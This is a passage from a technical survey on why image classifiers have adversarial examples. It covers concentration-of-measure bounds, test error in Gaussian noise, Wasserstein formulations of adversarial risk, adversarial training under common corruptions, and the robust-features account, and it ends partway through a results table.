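Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes d independent random numbers from a standard bell curve and turns them into an image, and moving these numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half the probability, any classifier whatever satisfies

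$$\Pr\big[\text{a change of length at most }\eta\text{ alters the label}\big]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

and the changed image is again one that the generator can produce. For η = 2L the right-hand side is 83%. If the images are as long on average as the vectors of random numbers, their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2 is a fifth of an image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

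The same argument offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images, then for at least 81% of images the same adversarial change, of length at most 2L, fools both. This is because the attacker has to leave the region where at least one classifier still gives the original label, and that region is hardly larger than the one where a single classifier gives it.

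Shafahi and colleagues drop the generator and assume instead that each class is spread out over the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half the cube, a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

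$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For a uniform class, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives 99.97%. For comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved the most general version of this result in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They call a distribution concentrated if most inputs lie close to any set that has a probability of at least one half. Under such a distribution, if a classifier has a fixed error rate, such as 1%, most inputs are close to one it gets wrong. The proof applies concentration twice, first to show that expanding the error set modestly covers half the inputs, and then to show that expanding it further covers nearly all of them.

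Many standard distributions qualify, including any in which the n parts of the input are independent and distance is the number of parts changed. An attacker then has to change only about √n parts. For example, if a classifier of random 10,000-bit strings errs on the 1% with the most ones, a misclassified string has at least about 5,116 ones, while a typical string has about 5,000. Changing about 116 zeros to ones, or 1.2% of the bits, therefore produces an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

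### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

People are a counterexample, because tiny changes to a picture seldom alter what they see in it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) take this as evidence that robust classifiers exist for images. They suspect that L is very large for any generator that fits real photographs. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust, smooth generators with very many random inputs can't describe natural images.

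Their own measurements support this reading. Using a generator with 100 random inputs trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated that for at least a quarter of images a change of 10% of the image's length must fool any classifier. An ordinary network needed far less:

| Largest change needed to fool the network on the most fragile quarter of images, as a share of image length | Generator's images only | Any change |
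|---|---|---|
| Limit for every classifier | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary network | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The theorem allows for a classifier 500 times as robust to arbitrary changes as the ordinary network, although nobody knows whether one exists. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that much of the difference between the two columns is avoidable. Their method replaces each input with the closest image that the generator can produce, and classifies that image instead. If an attacker moves a generated image by t, the closest generated image is at most t from the attacked one, and so at most 2t from the original. The new classifier is therefore at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as the old one was to changes on the manifold. The ordinary network was only about one-thirtieth as robust to arbitrary changes as to changes on the manifold, which is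 a much larger gap than this kind of geometry requires.

Shafahi and colleagues' bound is also weak when a class is not spread out. Suppose a class's images are distributed uniformly over a region that limits each of the 3,072 pixel values to half its range. Such a class is still far more varied than photographs of cats, but U is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound only becomes informative at a distance of about 18, ten times the length of an 8/255 change to every pixel value. In the max norm, the usual measure for photographs, the bound is weak even for images distributed uniformly over the full range. If a classifier's output depends only on whether one pixel value exceeds one half, an 8/255 attack can change it on just 6% of these images.

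Shafahi and colleagues separated the number of pixels from the content of images by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the Euclidean change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The Euclidean norm of the images also doubles, so higher resolution alone makes no difference to the robustness that is achievable. Ordinary networks still became more fragile on the larger digits, which they attributed to a weakness of training. But networks for CIFAR-10 were much more fragile than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have about as many pixel values. They concluded that the variety of the images matters more than their dimension. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the size of change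 allowed.

Gilmer and colleagues found a counterexample in real data. They drew a flat boundary across the direction in which MNIST digits vary most, so that 1% of digits lay beyond it. If a classifier got exactly those digits wrong, the average digit would be 6.59 from an error. A convolutional network that they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to an error of only 1.3. The distribution of digits therefore allows errors to be five times as far away as this network's were. A second boundary, drawn across a direction in which digits barely vary, cut off only one digit in 10,000 but lay at an average distance of 0.084, much like the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described.

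The sphere spreads its points evenly over 500 directions, whereas natural images of one class vary mainly in about 10 to 20. With bell-shaped variation in 20 equally important directions, a 5% error rate only guarantees an error at a distance equal to 37% (1.6/√20) of the typical distance from the class average, which is a large change to a picture. Concentration among natural images therefore can't account for errors a few pixel steps away. This is consistent with the results of Kindermans and Staats, who trained networks on squiggly lines and found that changes that stayed on the manifold rarely fooled them, while pixel changes usually did.

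### What counts as an error

The theorems of Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. apply to every classifier, including one that always gives the correct label. Under their assumptions, most inputs lie close to an input whose true class is different. If an attacker changes one into the other, the true class changes, and the classifier's answer should change too. In the theorems of Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al., an altered input is adversarial only if the classifier's answer differs from the altered input's true label, so a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples.

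*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) builds the distinction into the definition of adversarial risk. Like Petersen and Zech, it compares the classifier with a reference, such as human judgement, and ignores changes that alter the reference label. Under this definition, if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, its adversarial risk is zero, so accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict. The usual definition leads to the same conclusion if no natural input lies within the budget of a true class boundary. The paper cites a study in which people judged altered images, which suggests that CIFAR-10 fails this condition for changes of about 0.1 per pixel value. It is unclear whether the condition holds at 8/255, which is less than a third of that.

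Bubeck and colleagues point out that the concentric spheres have a simple robust classifier, which compares a point's distance from the origin with 1.15. This classifier makes no errors, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the networks' errors come from what they learned rather than from the task.

Bubeck and colleagues also considered whether a robust classifier might be hard to find even where one exists. For a finite family of candidates, choosing the one with the lowest adversarial loss on the sample requires only about as many examples as the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the computation can be prohibitive. They constructed a task in which an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as gradient training does.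 Nothing suggests that photographs resemble this task, but it shows that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that better training will find it.

### Random convolutional networks

Other theorems apply concentration to a network's random initial weights instead of its inputs. They hold for a single fixed input and need no assumption about how images are distributed. The earlier ones covered fully connected networks, but many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position.

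*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended earlier results with a short argument about rotations. Suppose that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the network's output, and that this sign is the label. Then half of all rotations of an input receive each label. By concentration of measure, nearly every rotation is close to one with the opposite label. The random first layer has no preferred direction, so the original input behaves like a randomly chosen rotation, and some small rotation of it will probably change the label. Daniely also proves a version for convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, which lack this sign symmetry. Neither proof shows how to find the change.

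In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, for a typical input x with N values, one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√N changes the label with probability at least 95%. A much shorter change would not work in general, since even a random linear classifier needs one of about that length. They show that the output's absolute value is at most a constant a, that its gradient has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3), or 4a/3, enough to turn a positive output negative.

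Their theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers that don't widen too quickly. Both papers also assume many channels, meaning many numbers at each position of the input. A colour photograph has three, so the theorems don't clearly cover networks that take raw pixels. The theorems do make it unsurprising that a convolutional network is fragile before training, but a trained network's weights are no longer random.

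### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues argue that earlier work measured the wrong dimension. The number of pixels is fixed and the dimension of natural images is low, but the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class can be large or small depending on training. They define this class region as every image x with p(c | x) > 0.9, where p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c. They sampled the region by starting from random static and raising the probability of the class in gradient steps until it passed 0.9.

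Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, it equals

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions. It gave 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of a class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. The figure of 500 is only a lower bound because an accurate one would need exponentially many samples.

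Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them to have such regions. The most robust network still had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across classes, and all the samples looked like noise. In one with a robust accuracy of 71%, static turned into a recognisable deer, dog and horse, and those three classes had ratios of 80 to 140.

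To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replace a class region by a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term is the distance in directions that the ellipsoid lacks. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Taking square roots, this is a fall from 22 to 7, which is still four times the length of an 8/255 change.

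### A cause or a redescription?

A region can have high dimension and still be far from most random images. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has the full dimension, but by the same formula a random image is more than 21 away from it. To be close, the region must also be large, and concentration of measure then implies that most random images are near it. By Shafahi and colleagues' inequality for the cube, a region of any shape that fills 10% of the cube lies within 1.44 of 99% of random static.

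The sampling method also ties the measured dimension to the distance the samples travel from static. Uniform static has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network needs only a slight change to classify static as a cat, the samples remain almost pure static and the ratio stays near that value. If it needs a large change, the samples move towards whatever the network has learned about cats, and the ratio drops. Salvatore and colleagues find that the distance shrinks as the dimension rises, but part of that relation comes from the procedure. A ratio of 3,060 therefore largely reflects the fact that small changes can make the network confident of any class.

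They checked that distances from natural images rise and fall with distances from static, so the measure is relevant to natural images. But comparing 18 trained networks can't establish whether the dimension of the class regions affects robustness or the reverse. Adversarial training might shrink the class regions by making the network robust. A better test would reduce the dimension directly and then attack the network. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, do something similar by training each layer to keep members of a class close together, and report less accuracy lost to FGSM and random noise. However, they measured hidden layers, not class regions, and resistance to a one-step attack like FGSM has often failed to carry over to stronger attacks.

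### What geometry adds to the ERM explanation

Concentration means that errors left over from a finite sample can be rare and still lie near most inputs, which removes one objection to claim (a). The squaring network trained on a million points had such errors, and unlimited data removed them. They were too rare to appear in any test set, but on a sphere in 500 dimensions even errors that rare can't be far from typical points. Concentration also means that robustness could improve much more slowly than accuracy as data accumulate, even if finite sampling were the only cause of adversarial examples.

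But the theorem takes the error rate as given. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their result replaces the question of why networks are vulnerable with the question of why they make a small number of errors. On the spheres, sample size, network design and a loss that favours typical points all contributed to the errors. The ReLU network still had errors after 50 million examples, whereas the squaring network had none.

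The error rate also doesn't determine how robust a classifier is in the norm that an attacker uses. An example in the spirit of Suggala and colleagues has one informative coordinate, which averages 4 in one class and −4 in the other, and 10,000 uninformative coordinates, all with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the informative coordinate errs on about 3 inputs in 100,000. A second classifier, which gives that coordinate a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 0.01, errs on about 5 in 100,000, and its boundary is almost as far from typical inputs in Euclidean distance. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.32, the first classifier errs on about one input in 10,000 and the second on practically all of them. The attacker can fool the second classifier by changing only the uninformative coordinates, which leaves the true class the same. Given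 enough data, ERM would select the first classifier, but the two error rates differ by only about 2 in 100,000, which is too small a difference to measure with an ordinary training sample.

The sphere argument is better justified for photographs when the distribution is a single image with Gaussian noise added, as in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). This is because the noise spreads evenly over every pixel value, however little natural images vary.

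## Errors on noisy images and worst-case distribution shift, from 2019

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples with an ordinary kind of distribution shift, Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel value. Networks misclassify some noisy copies of photographs that they classify correctly without noise. Ford and colleagues argue that, given how often this happens, we should also expect errors very close to the original photograph.

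### The half-space model

Take a linear classifier and one image that it classifies correctly. Its decision boundary is flat, and every point on the far side counts as an error, provided that the noise leaves the true class the same. The error set is therefore a half-space, which begins at some distance d from the image. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value also has a standard deviation of σ in the direction of the boundary. A noisy copy lands in the error set when that single component is larger than d. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then

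$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, which is negative for shares below one half.

Suppose that σ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. In a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise is about σ√n for n pixel values. With three values, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over that image alters each pixel value by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The contrast is greater for larger images. Gilmer's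 *The Robustness Problem* gives an example in which a 1% error rate on random changes of length 79 implies an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5.

The half-space model also explains Song and colleagues' finding that random noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size. An attack moves the image straight towards the decision boundary, while random noise moves it almost entirely parallel to the boundary. If noise lowers accuracy even slightly, an attack can succeed.

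### Do real networks fit the model?

The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on three CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most images were close to the formula's prediction. Training on noisy images and adversarial training both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

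With noise of 0.08 added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labels 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice through the photograph, this error and one found with random noise lie in the same connected region, which has a nearly straight edge. That is hard to reconcile with the early picture of adversarial examples as tiny isolated pockets. An attack not restricted to one wrong class found an error only 0.024 from the same panda. This does not contradict the prediction, which used only the poodle errors, but it shows that a distance estimated from one kind of error can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

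### The isoperimetric bound

Concentration of measure turns the half-space formula into a limit for every classifier. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of one image that a classifier gets wrong, and let ε\* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for μ below one half,

$$\varepsilon^*\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when the error set is a half-space, the counterpart here of a round cap on the sphere.

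Under this limit, with noise of 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of at most about three in ten million. Networks make far more errors than that. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and tested it with noise of 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, it misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies, so at least half of the noisy copies of each such image must lie within 0.31 of an error. All five networks in the main experiment had median distances close to the limit, so they could hardly have been more robust on noisy images without lower error rates in noise. Adversarial training helped mainly by lowering those error rates.

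The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph they were made from. A classifier could be right everywhere near the photograph and still make errors further out, where the noisy copies lie. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network comes close to this. It resists small changes to the pixels, apparently by rounding them towards black or white, but under noise of 0.3 its accuracy is 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. For clean images, the evidence linking noise to adversarial examples therefore comes from the measurements rather than the theorem. The bound also doesn't show that a classifier with errors close to an image will fail under noise, since those errors could occupy a region so thin that noise has practically no probability of landing in it.

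Even so, the link is useful for checking defences, because measuring accuracy on noisy images takes much less work than designing a new attack. Several published defences had seemed to work because they prevented attackers from finding useful gradients. Ford and colleagues found that none of those they tested improved accuracy on noisy images.

### Adversarial examples as the worst case of ordinary shift

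Gilmer concludes that an adversarial example is "the nearest error". Any classifier that makes errors has a nearest one, so its existence should not be surprising, and researchers should study robustness to distribution shift in general. On this view, networks learn any correlations that predict the label in the training data, and they fail when a shift breaks those correlations. Attackers find the worst such shift, but fog or a different camera can expose the same weakness.

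Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, show that a network can do well on ordinary test data using very little of the information in an image. They filtered ImageNet photographs to leave only fine detail, barely visible to people, and networks trained and tested on these images reached 50% accuracy. When only blurry patches of colour remained, accuracy was still above 30%. There is no reason to expect these networks to be robust, since training on such data doesn't penalise reliance on patterns that are easy to disturb.

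Distribution shifts that nobody designed can also greatly reduce accuracy while changing little that people notice. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on photographs with severe Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of them correctly. On a public version of the same test, whose images had been JPEG-compressed, its accuracy was only 10%, though people find it hard to tell the two versions apart.

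Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute adversarial examples to predictive patterns that people do not notice, agreed that networks should withstand much more than small pixel changes. They replied that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have. In their account, a network can be sensitive because it has learned something useful, so greater accuracy would not necessarily remove the problem. They saw other kinds of useful but incomprehensible patterns as further support for this account. Both sides attribute the problem to what networks learn from natural data, so they disagree mostly about which changes researchers should study.

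### The same risk, written as a shift

The claim that an attack is a worst-case shift can be stated exactly using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If each distribution is a pile of sand, many plans can rearrange the first pile into the second, and each plan has a longest distance that it moves any grain. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is that longest distance under the plan that makes it as short as possible. Here each grain is a labelled image, and its label must stay the same.

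Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the adversarial risk is the highest expected risk over all distributions Q within W∞ distance ε of the natural distribution P:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]\;=\;\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

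Strictly, both maxima are least upper bounds. If an attacker moves every image by at most ε, the resulting distribution Q is one of the distributions on the right. Conversely, any Q on the right can be reached by a plan that moves no image by more than ε, and an attacker can carry out that plan image by image. The loss depends only on where the images end up, so the two sides are equal.

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case expected risk over a set of distributions. Adversarial training is the special case that uses this particular set. In principle, distributionally robust optimisation could also deal with the finite sample, if the set around the training sample were large enough to include P. For photographs that set would be enormous, because new photographs differ from every training photograph by far more than 8/255 per pixel value. P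 therefore lies well outside the set that adversarial training covers.

### Shifts fixed in advance and shifts aimed at a model

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a game in which the learner chooses a model and the attacker then chooses the shift. The attacker's shift can therefore depend on the model, whereas a natural shift, such as one caused by a hospital's new scanner, is the same for every model.

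The two-dimensional example from the beginning shows why the order matters. The classifier f₂ = sign(x₁ + 100x₂) is right on every natural input, all of which have x₂ = 0. An attacker can make it wrong everywhere by subtracting 0.01 from both coordinates of the positive inputs and adding 0.01 to both coordinates of the negative ones. If a faulty camera always made this change, training on some of its pictures would fix the errors. The classifier f₃ = sign(x₁ − 100x₂) is right on all natural inputs and all inputs from the faulty camera. But an attacker who sees f₃ can reverse the change in x₂ and make f₃ wrong everywhere. Training on data from one fixed shift can therefore fix the errors that shift causes and still leave the model vulnerable to another shift of the same size. Adversarial training avoids this problem by recomputing the attack as the model changes.

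Some changes fall between these extremes because they suit a particular network but are the same for every image. Yin and colleagues added a single regular wave pattern to all ImageNet test photographs. For some patterns, accuracy fell below 10%, though people could still recognise the contents. The attacker needs to know which wave to use but doesn't have to look at the individual photographs.

### Attackers with a shared budget

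The infinity version of the Wasserstein distance limits the change to every image equally. Other Wasserstein distances limit an average over all images, so the attacker can change images near the decision boundary only slightly and change the rest more. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, point out that this makes the attacker strictly stronger. Suppose that half of the images have their nearest error at distance 0.3 and the other half at distance 0.6. With a limit of 0.5 per image, an attacker can fool only half of them. If only the root-mean-square change must stay below 0.5, the attacker can fool all of them, because moving every image to its nearest error gives a root-mean-square change of 0.47.

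Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, build attacks of this kind by first searching for misclassified inputs near each image, then dividing the budget among images to put as much probability as possible on errors. With a root-mean-square budget, their method produced the lowest accuracy on every CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet model they tested. Robust accuracy measured with the same budget for every image can therefore overstate how well a model withstands shifts of the same average size.

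They also prove that one model can have a lower average loss than another, using the loss minimised in training, and still make more errors. Suppose that in a two-class problem, a classifier gives the right class a probability just above one half everywhere within the budget. It makes no errors, but its average cross-entropy loss is about 0.693. Another classifier gives the right class slightly less than one half on 99% of images and is confidently right on the remaining 1%. It is wrong 99% of the time, yet its average loss is only about 0.686. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower loss made more errors. The equality between attacks and worst-case shifts holds for either measure, but minimising the worst-case training loss need not minimise the worst-case number of errors.

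### Does robustness to one shift carry over to another?

If adversarial examples were just the worst case of one general weakness, training against them should also help with milder shifts. The equality above guarantees this only for distributions within the perturbation budget. Fog, blur and contrast changes alter pixels by far more than 8/255, so experiments are needed to tell whether adversarial training helps with them.

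Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The noise-trained network had seen Gaussian noise of up to 0.1:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, without Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
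| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on images with noise or blur, but reduced it by more than 30 percentage points under the most severe fog and the most severe contrast change. Lower accuracy on unmodified images explains only part of that drop, because the adversarially trained network was only about 9 points less accurate on them.

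Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the frequencies each corruption affects. Noise and blur mostly affect an image's fine detail (high frequencies), while fog and contrast affect broad variations in brightness (low frequencies). Adversarial training and training on noise both make a network ignore fine detail and depend more on broad variations. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained in these two ways.

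An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that training on a corruption's frequencies is not enough to make a network robust to it. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, but accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, an existing mixture of varied image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 86%. It also raised accuracy under fog from 90% to 95%, even though Yin and colleagues had removed the transformations that directly change brightness or contrast.

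Later results for adversarial training seemed to conflict. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially under fog and contrast changes. The size of the perturbations used in training explains some of the disagreement. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured 74.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training with perturbations of up to 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. Training with larger perturbations gives more protection against attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images, which eventually cancels the gain on corrupted images. On 100 ImageNet classes, even the best perturbation size improved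 accuracy on corrupted images by less than one percentage point, and accuracy under fog and contrast changes still fell.

Measurements from 2026 are just as mixed. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five sets of small medical images and tested them under noise, blur, compression and other corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images in every set except one of chest X-rays for pneumonia. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on tissue images and from 27.7% to 60.9% on retinal scans, but on clean images it fell by 12 and 10 points respectively. All these corruptions were artificial, so a real change of scanner might give a different result.

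*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tests transfer between blur and noise, two ordinary corruptions, rather than adversarial perturbations. Transformers given extra training on blurred photographs improved on new blurred photographs but hardly changed on noisy ones, and extra training on noise did almost nothing for blur. Training on one corruption did not worsen performance on the other.

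### Backgrounds and other unreliable clues

Some distribution shifts change which objects and backgrounds appear together, rather than corrupting the image. A classifier that has mostly seen waterbirds in front of water may rely on the background and fail on a waterbird in a forest. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) evaluated twenty adversarially trained networks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, and so performed worse when the usual background was missing.

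This can happen in a linear model. If the model uses only the features that determine the answer, an attacker with a limited Euclidean perturbation budget can use all of it on those features. If the model also uses the background, the attacker has to spread the same budget over more features. The background is less predictive, but it becomes worth using because the attack disturbs it less. In the max norm, the attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so this advantage disappears unless the background feature has a larger scale and is harder to disturb.

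Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify cases where the opposite happens. In their model, one feature always agrees with the label, and another agrees with it often in training but only half the time in testing. Training with max-norm perturbations reduces reliance on the unreliable feature if that feature's link with the label is only moderately strong. It can also do so when the link is very strong, if the reliable feature separates the classes more clearly. The evidence comes from theory and synthetic data, but it fits the varied results on photographs, which depend on both the norm and the data set.

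Adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on, and each new distribution shift may disturb either the old patterns or the new ones. Adversarial training may therefore make a network more robust to some shifts and less robust to others.

### Does calling it a shift explain the error?

One objection is that "the inputs have shifted" describes the failure without explaining why the classifier fails. The Wasserstein equality strengthens this objection because it holds for every classifier, so it cannot explain why some are robust and others fragile. The classifiers f₁ and f₂ are evaluated over the same set of shifted distributions, yet their adversarial risks are 1% and 100%.

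The results on noise show more than this, because errors could have been much closer to the original images than the error rate in noise predicts, as they would be in a network with many tiny pockets of error. Mostly they weren't, so a theory of adversarial examples can't treat those examples as unrelated to a network's other mistakes. But Ford and colleagues take the error rate in noise as given, much as the theorem for concentric spheres takes the ordinary error rate as given. This leaves open why networks make mistakes on noisy images that people find easy.

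Gilmer's answer is that networks learn to rely on unreliable correlations in the training distribution. If so, these correlations should sometimes mislead networks even without distribution shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 unmodified images of the ImageNet validation set. They found 2,140 images (4.3%) that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of these images, which suggests that the detail had misled it.

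However, any two networks disagree on some images, and many of these images may simply lie near the ordinary network's decision boundary, where almost any change could change its answer. Another result suggests this: cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the set, but nearly as many others took their place. When the fine detail was transplanted into images that both networks classified correctly, the original wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The experiment shows that fragile patterns can cause errors on natural images, but not that each error has its own identifiable pattern behind it.

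Reliance on unreliable correlations in general can't be the cause either, because they make a network vulnerable to small attacks only if small changes can reverse them. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, which are much harder to attack, depend more on backgrounds, and that a background that stays correlated with the label can even improve robust accuracy. A background is a large, visible part of a picture, so a small perturbation can't easily replace water with trees.

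## Predictive features that people do not notice, from 2019

A photograph may contain faint patterns that predict its label and that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many such patterns are real regularities in ordinary image collections, and that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they learn them.

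### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

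$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

The weighted sum of 3,072 weak inputs described earlier is an example of a feature that is useful but not robustly useful. Each input leans towards the correct class by 0.02, with noise of 0.25. After rescaling, the correlation between the sum and the label is 0.98, but an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers it to −0.55. If each input leans by 0.1 instead, the correlation under attack is still 0.69, so the sum is robustly useful.

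Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so ERM has no reason to avoid non-robust ones.

### Training on what a robust network uses

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter them. They adversarially trained the network on CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and altered it in 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then gave the altered image x's label. Patterns that the robust network uses should match x, while all other patterns come from an unrelated image and can't predict the label.

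They then trained a new network on the filtered images by ordinary ERM, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they made another training set using an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ERM | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
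| Original | Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
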